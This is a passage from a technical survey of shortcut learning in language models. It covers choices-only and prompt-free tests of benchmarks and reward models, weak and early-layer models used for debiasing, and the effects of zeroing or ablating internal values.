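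These numbers support fair inference, but less strongly than they seem to. A written explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. The comparison is also skewed, because a model that has settled on the correct answer, for whatever reason, can more easily guess the question. For example, someone who picks "soda can" as the odd one out can then think of recycling. This problem affects the 42% from 2024 less, since the model had to write the question before answering it, though it may already have had an answer in mind.

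*BenchMarker* applies the distinction by counting a question as having a shortcut only if models answer it correctly from the choices alone and then fail to guess what it asked. The answers come from a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, choices-only accuracy was 83%, but only 6% of the questions counted as having a shortcut. On HellaSwag, 31% of the questions did.

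The rule may miss some real shortcuts because the model gives its answer before it guesses the question. It can also wrongly count an answer as a shortcut, because a model that eliminates three false statements has used relevant knowledge even if it never guesses the question. The true share of shortcuts on TruthfulQA is probably above 6% and well below 83%.

One intervention does clearly identify a shortcut. An ARC question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other items belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

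As with NLI, a model's success without the question doesn't show what it does when it has the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 questions in pairs that have the same two choices but different correct answers, so a model that ignores the questions cannot beat 50%. They ranked 12 models on the original benchmarks and on the new questions, and the rankings were nearly the same. Kendall's τ (a measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 is perfect) was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of examples in the prompt.

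Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models' ranks were not due to choices-only shortcuts. The rankings would also stay the same if every model gained about equally from shortcuts, so the absolute scores could still be too high. In 2026, Balepur and colleagues similarly found that removing the questions with shortcuts left the order of ten models unchanged, and that the models were on average no more accurate on those questions than on the rest.

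The results on SuperGPQA are more worrying. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered without reasoning, they scored almost as well with the questions removed as with them included, so shortcuts may account for much of their accuracy on the full input. All three did noticeably better with the question than without it when they used reasoning.

### Reward models without the prompt

A reward model scores a chatbot's response to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual design, in which the model reads the prompt and response as one text and a linear layer turns the last token's representation into a score. Hiding the prompt is therefore another partial-input test. A good response to one prompt can be useless for another, so if the scores stay the same without the prompt, the model may be rewarding length, formatting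 or tone.

A model can learn to ignore the prompt because the people who label its training data usually compare two responses to the same prompt. It can often predict which response they preferred from general quality, without checking whether either one answers the prompt. In *RRM* (2024), Tianqi Liu and colleagues argued that ordinary training cannot separate preferences that depend on the prompt from artefacts that don't. They added comparisons in which the losing response was written for a different prompt, much as Elazar and colleagues added swapped premises.

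*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, a 2025 paper by Yuhui Xu and colleagues, removed the problem statement from reasoning tasks and found that the reward models' scores hardly changed. The scores changed considerably when numbers were altered or the order of the steps was disrupted. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models reward coherent-looking reasoning more than an understanding of the problem. Part of this result has a more charitable explanation, because a worked solution often repeats the problem's quantities and goal, so a careful reader could check much of it without the problem statement.

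*Poolwise* (2026) replaced the prompt instead of removing it. With the original response, reward models gave the original prompt the highest score 94 to 97% of the time. This could happen if some prompts raise the score of any response, so the experiment also paired every prompt with the same fixed reply. The original prompt then beat randomly chosen ones 19 to 21% of the time, which is chance level. The models' scores evidently depended on whether the prompt and response belonged together.

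Noticing a mismatch is a low standard, however, because a model can do it just by checking whether both texts are about the same subject. *Poolwise* also used prompts for related tasks, which are harder to tell apart. With the fixed reply, five models were at chance on these too, but two others still preferred the original prompt 43% and 47% of the time. For those two, part of the apparent match came from the prompt alone.

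The response alone also affected the scores. On 356 prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset, all 17 released reward models gave responses to the longer prompts lower average scores than responses to the shorter ones, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Substantial differences remained when the models scored all the responses under the same generic prompt. These could reflect real differences in quality as well as length or style, and a test without the original prompts cannot separate quality from the other two.

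## Early layers as a weak model

Researchers can also weaken the model and leave the text intact. They assume that a classifier with little capacity or little training learns shortcuts before it learns the task. Such a classifier could then serve as the biased model even if nobody knows what the shortcut is. One option that takes little compute is an early read-out, a small classifier attached to one of the first layers of a larger network.

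A method built on a read-out from BERT's third layer raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 71.2%. But the same read-out labels 68% of MNLI's training pairs correctly, and without extra constraints these include some pairs that seem to require doing the task rather than using shortcuts. Shortcuts also occur in later layers. An early read-out seems to work as a biased model mainly because it can't do large parts of the task.

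### Weak models as biased models

In 2020, three groups used weak models to find shortcuts. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) weakened BERT by training it on very few examples. To see what BERT learns first, they planted a shortcut in MNLI by adding a number to 30% of the hypotheses. Each number stood for a label, usually the correct one. After three passes through 2,000 training pairs, BERT scored 98% on test pairs with the right number, 8% on pairs with a wrong number and 61% on pairs with no number.

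The 61% shows that BERT had learned something besides the planted shortcut. On ordinary MNLI, ten models trained this way scored between 61% and 65%. They got 79 to 85% right where a simple word-overlap classifier succeeds and 56 to 59% where it fails. The gap suggests they relied on overlap, but 56% is far above the 33% expected from guessing, so they must also have learned other shortcuts or some of the task itself.

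In *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues trained a much smaller network on all of MNLI, a TinyBERT with two layers and about 4 million parameters. It scored 67% on MNLI. On HANS it got 99.8% of the entailments right but only 0.4% of the non-entailments, so it followed the overlap rule almost perfectly. They also sorted 1,000 training pairs on which the model was confidently wrong. It had labelled 46% of them contradictions, nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation word, and 51% entailments, mostly when the sentences shared at least five words. This is good evidence about the model's errors, but it doesn't show how the model reached its correct answers.

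Both groups trained the weak model first and then used it in a product of experts. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, found that this always worked poorly with their own weak models, sometimes leaving the main model close to chance. They thought that the weak models had learned far more than the shortcut. They therefore trained the weak and main models together with the loss

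L = L_combined + 0.2 · L_weak.

The second term encourages the weak model to learn whatever it can, which leaves the harder patterns to the main model. Each model must also predict the label as well as it can from its own features. If both sets of features contain the same information, the combined prediction counts it twice, so training tends to remove it from one of them. For NLI, the weak model was a bag-of-words network, which ignores word order.

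The table shows how BERT-base's accuracy changed with each biased model.

| Biased model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on 2,000 pairs | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 |
| TinyBERT | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| Bag-of-words network, trained jointly | 84.3 → 83.3 | 61.0 → 64.4 |

With TinyBERT, accuracy on the HANS pairs that are not entailments rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, while accuracy on the entailments fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. Part of the gain therefore came from answering "entailment" less often.

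The approach fails if the weak model is too good. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a 41-million-parameter model, the main model correctly labelled 97% of HANS's non-entailments, but only 3% of its entailments and 28% of MNLI. The larger weak model already labelled most pairs correctly and confidently, so the main model learned mostly from the few pairs that the weak model got wrong because the usual evidence pointed to the wrong label.

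Debiasing with a weak model also doesn't correct every shortcut the weak model has learned. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) used debiased focal loss with both kinds of weak model and tested the results on entailment pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word. Ordinary BERT scored 78.5%. The score fell to 74.8% with a weak model trained on few examples and to 72.4% with a small one, although both improved scores on HANS. Correcting for word overlap probably makes a model more reluctant to answer "entailment", which is the right answer for every pair in this test.

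### Ghaddar's self-debiasing method

Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, took the weak model from inside the main one. For each batch of sentence pairs, their method works as follows:

1. BERT-base processes the pairs through its first three layers.
2. The biased model reads the third layer's representation hᵢ of every token i. It gives each token an attention weight aᵢ, computes the weighted sum Σ aᵢhᵢ and turns it into label probabilities. It has about half a million parameters.
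3. The method adds random noise to each token's representation in proportion to aᵢ. The words that matter most to the biased model therefore become the least reliable for the main one.
4. The remaining nine layers process the noisy representations, and the main classifier predicts the label from the last one.
5. Each model's loss on a pair is multiplied by a weight that depends on the other model's prediction.

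Write b for the probability that the biased model gives the correct label, and p for the main model's. The weights are

w_main = 1 − b if b > 0.8, and 1 otherwise;

w_biased = p if p < 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

The first weight adds a threshold to the reweighting from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, so it only reduces the weight of pairs that are very easy for the biased model. A pair with b = 0.90 has a weight of 0.10, but one with b = 0.75 keeps its full weight. On MNLI, the method reduces the weight of about 18% of the training pairs.

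The other weight keeps the biased model weak. If the main model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.20, the pair gets a fifth of its usual weight in the biased model's training. The biased model learns mostly from pairs whose correct label the main model already gives a high probability.

Ghaddar and colleagues tested the method on MNLI, QQP's question pairs and FEVER, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. FEVER's harder test, Symmetric, balances the claims so that their wording alone doesn't predict the label. The scores are accuracies averaged over six runs.

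| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Full method | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 63.8 | 90.2 | 46.5 |
| Without noise | 83.7 | 68.6 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 90.4 | 42.4 |
| Without w_main | 84.0 | 62.8 | 85.1 | 57.4 | 91.0 | 36.7 |
| Without w_biased | 81.5 | 64.6 | 83.9 | 60.3 | 89.3 | 39.7 |

The method raised scores on all three harder tests and slightly lowered them on MNLI and QQP. Most of the gain came from reweighting the main model's examples. Noise without this reweighting raised the HANS score by only 0.4 points. Keeping the biased model weak was also important, since the gain on HANS fell from 8.8 points to 2.2 when it was not kept weak.

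These scores are somewhat optimistic because Ghaddar and colleagues tuned the method on the harder tests. But they used the same settings for all three tasks, which limits how closely the method could fit any one of them.

### What truncation removes and keeps

To recognise the contradiction in the bamboo pair, a model has to connect "not" with "taking money", connect "selling" with receiving money, and compare the two. Some of these steps depend on others, so they probably need several layers, and stopping early removes the later layers.

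The word "not" is available before the first layer, and finding the same word in both sentences may take only one round of attention. TinyBERT's HANS scores show that two layers can follow the overlap rule, at least in a network trained as a whole. This is encouraging for early read-outs because overlap had the largest effect of the MNLI shortcuts that *UNMASK* verified. It changed the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points.

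However, features that are simple to compute are not always spurious, and shortcuts are not always simple.

| | Shortcut | Task signal |
|---|---|---|
| Probably available early | "Not" as a sign of contradiction | "Terrible" in a film review |
| Probably needs more layers | A complete clause copied from the premise | Who is selling to whom |

An early read-out separates the rows of this table, while a biased model should separate the columns.

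Ghaddar and colleagues report that their biased model gave "entailment" a probability of 0.95 for "right after the war" and "Just after the war ended". They present this as a case of high word overlap, but the two phrases also mean nearly the same thing, so the easy answer is right for a good reason. In training, such a pair would still have a weight of only 0.05.

Another pair contrasts "his knees were bothering him" with "He was in tip-top condition". It has no negation word and little word overlap, so recognising the contradiction seems to require knowing what the phrases mean. Without example reweighting, the biased model still gave the correct label a probability of 0.77. Reweighting reduced that probability to zero, but reduced the model's overall accuracy on MNLI's training pairs only from 69.7% to 67.9%.

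Clark and colleagues found a partial remedy for questions about images. The words "How many" are a simple cue, but also a good reason to expect a number. At test time, they therefore ruled out answers to which the weak model gave extremely low probability and used the main model to choose among the rest. This raised accuracy on a test with changed answer patterns from 66.1% to 68.4%, so the weak model had learned some useful evidence.

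The same problem affects measures based on training time. Du and colleagues compare the words that matter to a model after one pass through the data with those that matter at the end of training. If the prediction and the important words are the same at both points, they treat the pair as more likely to contain a shortcut. A pair the model learned early for a good reason would get the same score.

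A shortcut that an early read-out misses may do less harm. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that in image and medical data, spurious features hurt generalisation only when they were easier for the model than the real ones. But a shortcut can be too complex for BERT's first three layers and still be easier than the task. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls the assumptions that spurious features are simpler or faster to learn "tenuous", although it proves a preference for the shortcut in one mathematical model.

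### Which examples early layers get wrong

If early layers rely on shortcuts, they should fail on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Waterbirds. After one pass through the training data, read-outs from the early layers of an image network misclassified nearly all the birds on unusual backgrounds. The final layer misclassified far fewer.

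The reverse inference, from an error to membership in the worst-served group, is much weaker. When they used errors to identify that group, only about 10 to 20% of the selected examples belonged to it. For negation in MNLI, the share would probably be even lower, because only 1.7% of training pairs have a negation word in the hypothesis and a label other than contradiction. If a read-out is wrong on 32% of pairs, as Ghaddar's was, these pairs can make up at most about 5% of its errors. Some of the other misclassified pairs may go against different shortcuts, but many could simply be hard.

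Tiwari and colleagues found that errors on the unusual birds were more confident than other errors, so they based their weights on confidence. They used distillation, in which a small student network learns to imitate a larger teacher. If the read-out is wrong and its two highest probabilities differ by m, the student's imitation loss on that example has the weight

w = exp(β · m^α).

If the read-out is right, the weight is 1. With the paper's MNLI settings, β = 3 and α = 0.2, a confident error with m = 0.8 has a weight of 17.6. An uncertain error with m = 0.1 has a weight of 6.6, so even it counts for much more than a correct answer.

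With DistilBERT as the student, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.0% under plain distillation to 78.9% on MNLI, and from 74.0% to 78.3% on CivilComments. The MNLI gain probably overstates the value of early read-outs. Ordinary training reached only 50.7% average accuracy on MNLI, far below the 80% or so that BERT models usually get. DeTT, a distillation method that finds difficult examples from the errors of a separately trained model, reached 77.9% worst-group accuracy, only one point lower. The teachers had also learned from group labels, so the students benefited from knowledge of the shortcut.

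### Where networks use shortcuts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, attached a classifier to every layer of BERT and trained the network on QQP. All the layers did about equally well on question pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer, but layers 1 to 5 did much worse than the later layers on pairs where it gives the wrong one. Wang and colleagues conclude that early and late layers both contain the shortcut features, but the early layers contain less of the other information the task requires.

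Audio networks show a similar pattern. *SpurAudio* (2026) measured how much accuracy falls when sounds no longer have their usual background noise. In one network, accuracy already fell by 5 to 10 points at intermediate layers, including the first, and by about 10 points at the end.

A read-out can show that a layer contains enough information to use a shortcut, but not where the full network uses it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (*Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, 2025) studied where a GPT-2 sentiment classifier uses a shortcut. They inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews, but accuracy fell by 33 points on test reviews where the name pointed to the wrong label.

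They then replaced internal values from one run of the model with values from another to find which parts caused the difference. The first layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, added information to the name. A few attention heads in the last two of GPT-2's twelve layers then used that information to shift the prediction towards a label. Transferring only the activity along this path reproduced 57% of the accuracy drop on positive reviews, so the path is a large part of the mechanism but not all of it.

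A read-out from layer 2 could learn which name goes with which label, because the name is already present at that layer. But the trained network links names to labels largely near its final layers. The name being available early therefore doesn't mean that the full model makes its decision early.

The representation of negation also develops across layers. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) finds that layers 4 to 6 are mainly responsible for representing what a negation means. A read-out from layer 2 would keep the word "not" but miss most of this processing, as a biased view of the negation shortcut should. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) traces failures in larger language models to later layers, where shortcut mechanisms override correct processing. An early read-out would miss both the correct processing and these late shortcuts.

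The evidence that most favours early layers comes from Meissner and colleagues, who searched for weights to remove from a trained BERT to make it rely less on shortcuts. The search removed more weights from the early layers. But they point out that the last layers are more specific to the task, so the search may have removed fewer weights there because doing so would have reduced accuracy more.

### Reweighting examples or forcing indecision

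When Ghaddar's read-out treats good evidence as a shortcut, the main model learns less from that pair. As the equations define it, the read-out's loss updates only the read-out, not BERT's layers. The main model can still learn to use the same evidence from other pairs.

FairFlow trains the prediction read from BERT's first two layers to be undecided, which can change the layers themselves. If the training fully succeeds, no small classifier can predict the label from layer 2. But the third layer receives only the second layer's output, so later layers can't recover information lost there. Hiding the shortcut might require the first two layers to represent "taking money" and "not taking money" more similarly, even though the main classifier needs to tell them apart.

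The network could avoid this damage by storing the information in a form that later layers can use but the read-out cannot. The read-out could also learn to ignore its input, as FairFlow's heads might. In both cases, the main model keeps useful features but can also keep the shortcut. For example, the late attention heads in the GPT-2 experiment could still connect an actor's name with a label as long as the name remained available.

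Wang and colleagues tried a different approach, called DeRC. During training, they add the fourth layer's representation to the last layer's before the final classifier, and they remove it afterwards. Write h₄ and h₁₂ for the two representations. The label scores during training are

W(h₄ + h₁₂) + c = Wh₄ + (Wh₁₂ + c).

Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the corresponding probabilities and rescaling them, so DeRC is a product of experts in which both experts share the weights W. Because h₄ already supplies the shortcut, encoding it in h₁₂ too does less to reduce the loss. The final classifier's loss doesn't update the fourth layer through this added connection.

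DeRC raised HANS accuracy from 62.3% to 72.6% and lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 82.8%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth layer also contains useful features, which the last layer may learn to leave out. When they added some of h₄ back at test time, MNLI accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy on pairs that go against the shortcut fell considerably. The fourth layer evidently contains both useful features and shortcuts, and removing or restoring all of it does not separate them.

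### How much the choice of layer matters

The best layer varies between experiments, and so does the answer to whether early layers of BERT work at all.

| Experiment | Network | Layers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | BERT-base | 3 and 6 | No improvement |
| Ghaddar and colleagues | BERT-base | 2 to 5 | Best at 3 or 4 |
| Wang and colleagues | BERT-base | 1 to 7 | All worked; 1 and 2 slightly worse |
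| Tiwari and colleagues | DistilBERT | 1 to 3 | Best at 1 for CivilComments and 2 for MNLI |

Wang and colleagues explain the slightly lower scores at layers 1 and 2 by suggesting that a read-out this early may miss shortcuts that depend on grammar. If the read-out comes from too late a layer, it learns more of the task. In an image network with several blocks of layers, Clark and colleagues found that reading after the first block worked best, while the second was slightly worse and the third gave negative results.

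Layer 3 of BERT failed as a weak model for Clark and colleagues but worked for Ghaddar and colleagues, so depth cannot explain the difference. Clark and colleagues suspect that even BERT's lower layers are too powerful for this role. Ghaddar's method limits this problem by ignoring the read-out unless its confidence is very high and by keeping the read-out away from hard pairs.

Wang and colleagues also tried the fourth layer's predictions in an ordinary product of experts. HANS accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 10.3 for DeRC at the same layer. On PAWS, the ordinary version scored 59.2%, close to DeRC's 59.8%, but its accuracy on QQP fell from 91.0% to 79.7%. How a method uses an early layer's predictions can therefore matter more than which early layer it uses.

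Choosing the layer usually requires some knowledge of the shortcut. Ghaddar and colleagues used the harder test sets, Tiwari and colleagues used validation groups, and Wang and colleagues looked at pairs sorted by word overlap. Utama and colleagues did not need this knowledge to decide how many examples to show their weak model. They required 60 to 70% accuracy on unseen training pairs and a confidence above 0.9 for more than 90% of predictions. A researcher could choose a layer by the same rule, but a model that had learned the easier part of the task rather than the shortcut would also pass.

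## Zeroing and disturbing internal values

Zeroing internal values leaves the text intact but damages the model's representation of it. Cheng and Amiri describe a representation with 90% of its values set to zero as "much less meaningful". Zeroing had the highest HANS score of any single operator in their ablation, though that ablation is unreliable.

Experiments on similar representations suggest that a tenth of the values can preserve much of the information about the answer. We also have no reason to expect random zeroing to spare the shortcut features more than the task signal. Adding noise to a model's word embeddings makes more sense when the shortcut is text length, because noise doesn't change the number of words. Shen, Zheng and colleagues used noise this way to train a reward model in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), but their biased model seems to have learned content as well as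 length.

### Differences from dropout

Write h for the representation, a list of 768 values in BERT-base, and m for a random list of zeros and ones of the same length. The damaged representation is

h′ = m ⊙ h,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists value by value. At a rate of 90%, m contains about 77 ones.

Dropout, a standard training technique, also sets random values to zero, but it does so for the opposite reason.

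| | Dropout in BERT | Cheng and Amiri's zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of values set to zero | 10% | 90% |
| Place | Throughout the network | Final representation only |
| Desired prediction | The correct label | Equal probability for every label |
| Remaining values | Scaled up to compensate | No scaling described |

Dropout trains a network to give the right answer whichever values are missing, which encourages it to spread the evidence across many values. Training a model to be undecided on zeroed representations could have the opposite effect. A head can predict the label from 77 random values only if many values contain evidence, so the encoder could lower the loss by concentrating the evidence in a few values, each of which survives in only one view in ten. But the word "not" could still determine those values, so the encoder would have moved the evidence without relying any less on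 the shortcut.

The missing scaling affects how to interpret a model's confidence. Suppose a linear classifier without a bias term scores "contradiction" 6 points above each of the other two labels, which gives it a probability of 99.5%. Zeroing 90% of the values shrinks the gap to 0.6 on average, and a gap of 0.6 gives a probability of 48%. "Contradiction" still has the highest score, and multiplying the remaining values by ten, as dropout would, restores the average gap to 6. Some of the lost confidence therefore comes from the smaller values rather than lost evidence.

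### When the evidence is spread evenly

An invented example shows what random zeroing does to a shortcut and to the task signal. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each of the 768 values is slightly higher on average in one class than in the other. The difference is δ standard deviations, and the noise in each value is independent of the rest. Adding up n values multiplies the difference by n but the noise only by √n, so the separation between the classes is

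separation = δ · √n.

With the best threshold, accuracy is Φ(separation / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping 10% of the values multiplies the separation by √0.1, or about 0.32. In the table, the task signal starts with a separation of 6 and the shortcut with 2.

| Values kept | Task signal: separation | Accuracy | Shortcut: separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (100%) | 6.0 | 99.9% | 2.0 | 84% |
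| 384 (50%) | 4.2 | 98% | 1.4 | 76% |
| 77 (10%) | 1.9 | 83% | 0.63 | 62% |
| 8 (1%) | 0.6 | 62% | 0.2 | 54% |

With 90% of the values zeroed, the task signal still predicts the label almost as well as the undamaged shortcut did. It also remains three times as strong as the shortcut at every zeroing rate, so no rate produces a biased view. This simplified illustration ignores the variation in which values survive, and real networks don't spread evidence this evenly.

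Zeroing could favour the shortcut if the network stored it more redundantly than the task signal. If k values each contain a full copy of a feature, at least one copy survives with probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 10% for one copy, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. But the network could just as well store the task signal more redundantly, in which case zeroing would favour the task signal.

In a classifier trained on NLI, the shortcut and the intended reasoning may not be separate by the final layer, because training shapes that layer to predict the label. In the bamboo example, the word "not" and the comparison between selling sticks and not taking money both count towards "contradiction", and they probably change many of the same values. Zeroing those values weakens the evidence for "contradiction" from both sources.

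### How few values a classifier needs

BERT-base has 9,984 internal values per token across its embedding layer and twelve later layers. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on several tasks, ranked the values of its sentence-level token by usefulness, and trained new classifiers on the most useful ones. The table shows how many values were enough to keep at least 97% of the performance achieved with all 9,984.

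| Task | Values needed |
|---|---|
| QQP | 10 |
| MNLI | 30 |
| SST-2 | 30 |
| QNLI | 40 |
| MRPC | 190 |
| RTE | 320 |

Thirty values are far fewer than the 77 that are left after Cheng and Amiri's zeroing, but Dalvi and colleagues chose theirs carefully and from every layer. In another experiment, which is closer to random removal, they grouped values that rose and fell together and kept one random member of each group. This removed 85% of BERT's values without lowering average accuracy, which means many of the values were near-duplicates. Unlike random zeroing, however, the grouping ensured that one value remained for each distinct pattern.

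Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, removed values at random from image networks. A new classifier trained on a random 20% of the values in ResNet50's last hidden layer came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of pictures in ten classes. Different random selections gave similar results. To keep 90% of the full accuracy, they could discard 90% of the values on CIFAR10 but only 20% on a dataset with 102 kinds of flowers. NLI has three labels, so by this pattern an NLI classifier should stay accurate after many values are removed.

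Text encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers for searching or classifying, are similarly robust. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six of them on 26 tasks. Removing a random half of the numbers reduced performance by less than 10%. One encoder, E5-Mistral, kept 90% of its performance with a tenth of its numbers.

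They attribute this robustness to "degrading" dimensions, whose removal raises the score. On classification, 430 of E5-large's 1,024 dimensions are degrading. But removing any one dimension changed the model's average score by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so a simpler reading is that hardly any single dimension matters.

A rate of 90% may be close to the point where performance starts to fall quickly. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) found in *To MRL or not to MRL* that ordinary encoders, including ones they trained from BERT, lost little performance until about 80% of the dimensions were removed. The effect also varies widely between encoders. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), E5-large lost about 13 points when reduced to an eighth of its dimensions, while two larger encoders still classified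 well with only eight dimensions, or 0.2% of the original.

These results probably overstate what FairFlow's head can recover. The experiments removed the same positions from every text, so a classifier could learn to use the ones that remained. Random zeroing can leave different positions each time, so the head has to work with any of them. Even so, the loss was only 13 points, which suggests that much of the meaning remained.

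Removing internal values harms text generation more than classification. When Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the final representation of Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU fell from 68% to between 58% and 59%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 76% to about 1%. A written solution requires many correct predictions in a row, so small errors can add up. The MMLU result is the better guide for NLI, which requires only one prediction.

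Cheng and Amiri could check their claim directly by freezing a trained BERT, zeroing 90% of its final representation and training a new classifier on the result. The classifier's accuracy on MNLI would show how much information about the label survives, and its accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in HANS would help show whether that information comes mainly from word overlap.

### Outlier dimensions

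Some values matter much more than others. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found two positions in BERT-base, 308 and 381, with unusually large parameters in most layers. They fine-tuned BERT and then switched off both positions in every layer by setting 48 parameters to zero. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.1% to 56.2%. Switching off a random pair of other positions had almost no effect.

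When Kovaleva and colleagues switched off the same two positions before fine-tuning, MNLI accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. BERT could evidently do the task without them, so the larger drop when they were removed after fine-tuning doesn't mean that they contained a third of its information about NLI. Kovaleva and colleagues also changed every layer, while Cheng and Amiri change only the last representation, after BERT has finished processing the text.

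Outlier dimensions in the last layer can contain the answer. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on tasks with two labels. They then kept only the value with the highest variance and chose a label based on whether it was above or below a threshold. The table compares the full model's accuracy with the accuracy from this single value.

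| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.9 → 77.6 | 94.4 → 63.9 | 91.8 → 91.7 |
| QNLI | 90.1 → 69.7 | 92.8 → 59.7 | 87.8 → 85.9 |
| QQP | 90.1 → 68.3 | 91.0 → 81.5 | 89.4 → 86.9 |

One value was nearly enough for GPT-2 but not for BERT or RoBERTa, though BERT had other values that worked better. On QNLI, using only BERT's value with the fifth-highest variance lost just 0.56% of the full model's accuracy. If several values each contain almost the whole answer, random zeroing will often leave at least one of them. If only one does, the damaged view will contain almost the whole answer a tenth of the time and much less of it the rest of the time.

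In either case, the model's label prediction survives, and the value doesn't show whether that prediction came from word overlap or from the meaning of the sentences. A biased view should contain the shortcut but not the prediction.

Zeroing can be selective if researchers choose which values to zero. *Less is MoE* (2026) reports that zeroing twelve internal dimensions of Qwen1.5-MoE, chosen for their importance, lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.9% to 0.8% but left its multiple-choice knowledge largely intact. A similar search might find values that matter for a shortcut but not for the task. However, researchers would need to know the shortcut to find examples that separate it from the task.

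### Zero, mean and optimal values

Setting a value to zero removes the information it contains, but it also inserts a number that the rest of the network may never have received there. Suppose two labels are equally common, one internal value averages 5.2 for contradictions and 4.8 for everything else, and a classifier answers "contradiction" when the value is above 5. Setting the value to 0 makes the classifier reject "contradiction" every time, because 0 acts as very strong evidence against it. Setting it to the average, 5, removes the same information but favors neither label.

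Setting an internal value to zero and setting it to its average can have very different effects in large language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few internal values in LLaMA2-7B are thousands of times larger than the typical one. These values appear at fixed positions and barely change from text to text. Setting four of them to zero lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while zeroing four ordinary values did no harm. Setting the four large values to their averages left accuracy at 68.94%. An average contains no information about the particular text, so the damage must have come from the zeros rather than from the loss of that information.

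Not every model is this sensitive. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
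| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse, and one model, OLMo-2-7B, had no such values. Training may be part of the reason. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers avoided the usual outliers by changing the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights.

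The average is not always the best replacement either. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the input. "Spoofing" happens when the replacement makes the network treat the input as a different one, or puts the network into a state that never occurred in training. To minimise spoofing, they search for the constant a* that changes the model's predictions least:

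a* = argminₐ E[ loss( M(X, a), M(X) ) ],

where M(X) is the model's normal prediction for the input X, and M(X, a) is its prediction when the component always has the value a. Zero is also a constant, so it deletes no more information than a* does. If zero does more damage, the difference must be spoofing.

They tested this on GPT-2, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward block at a time. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean, so about 89% of the damage from zeroing was spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zeroing too aggressive, since the researchers had to keep more of the network to maintain its performance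 than they did with the mean.

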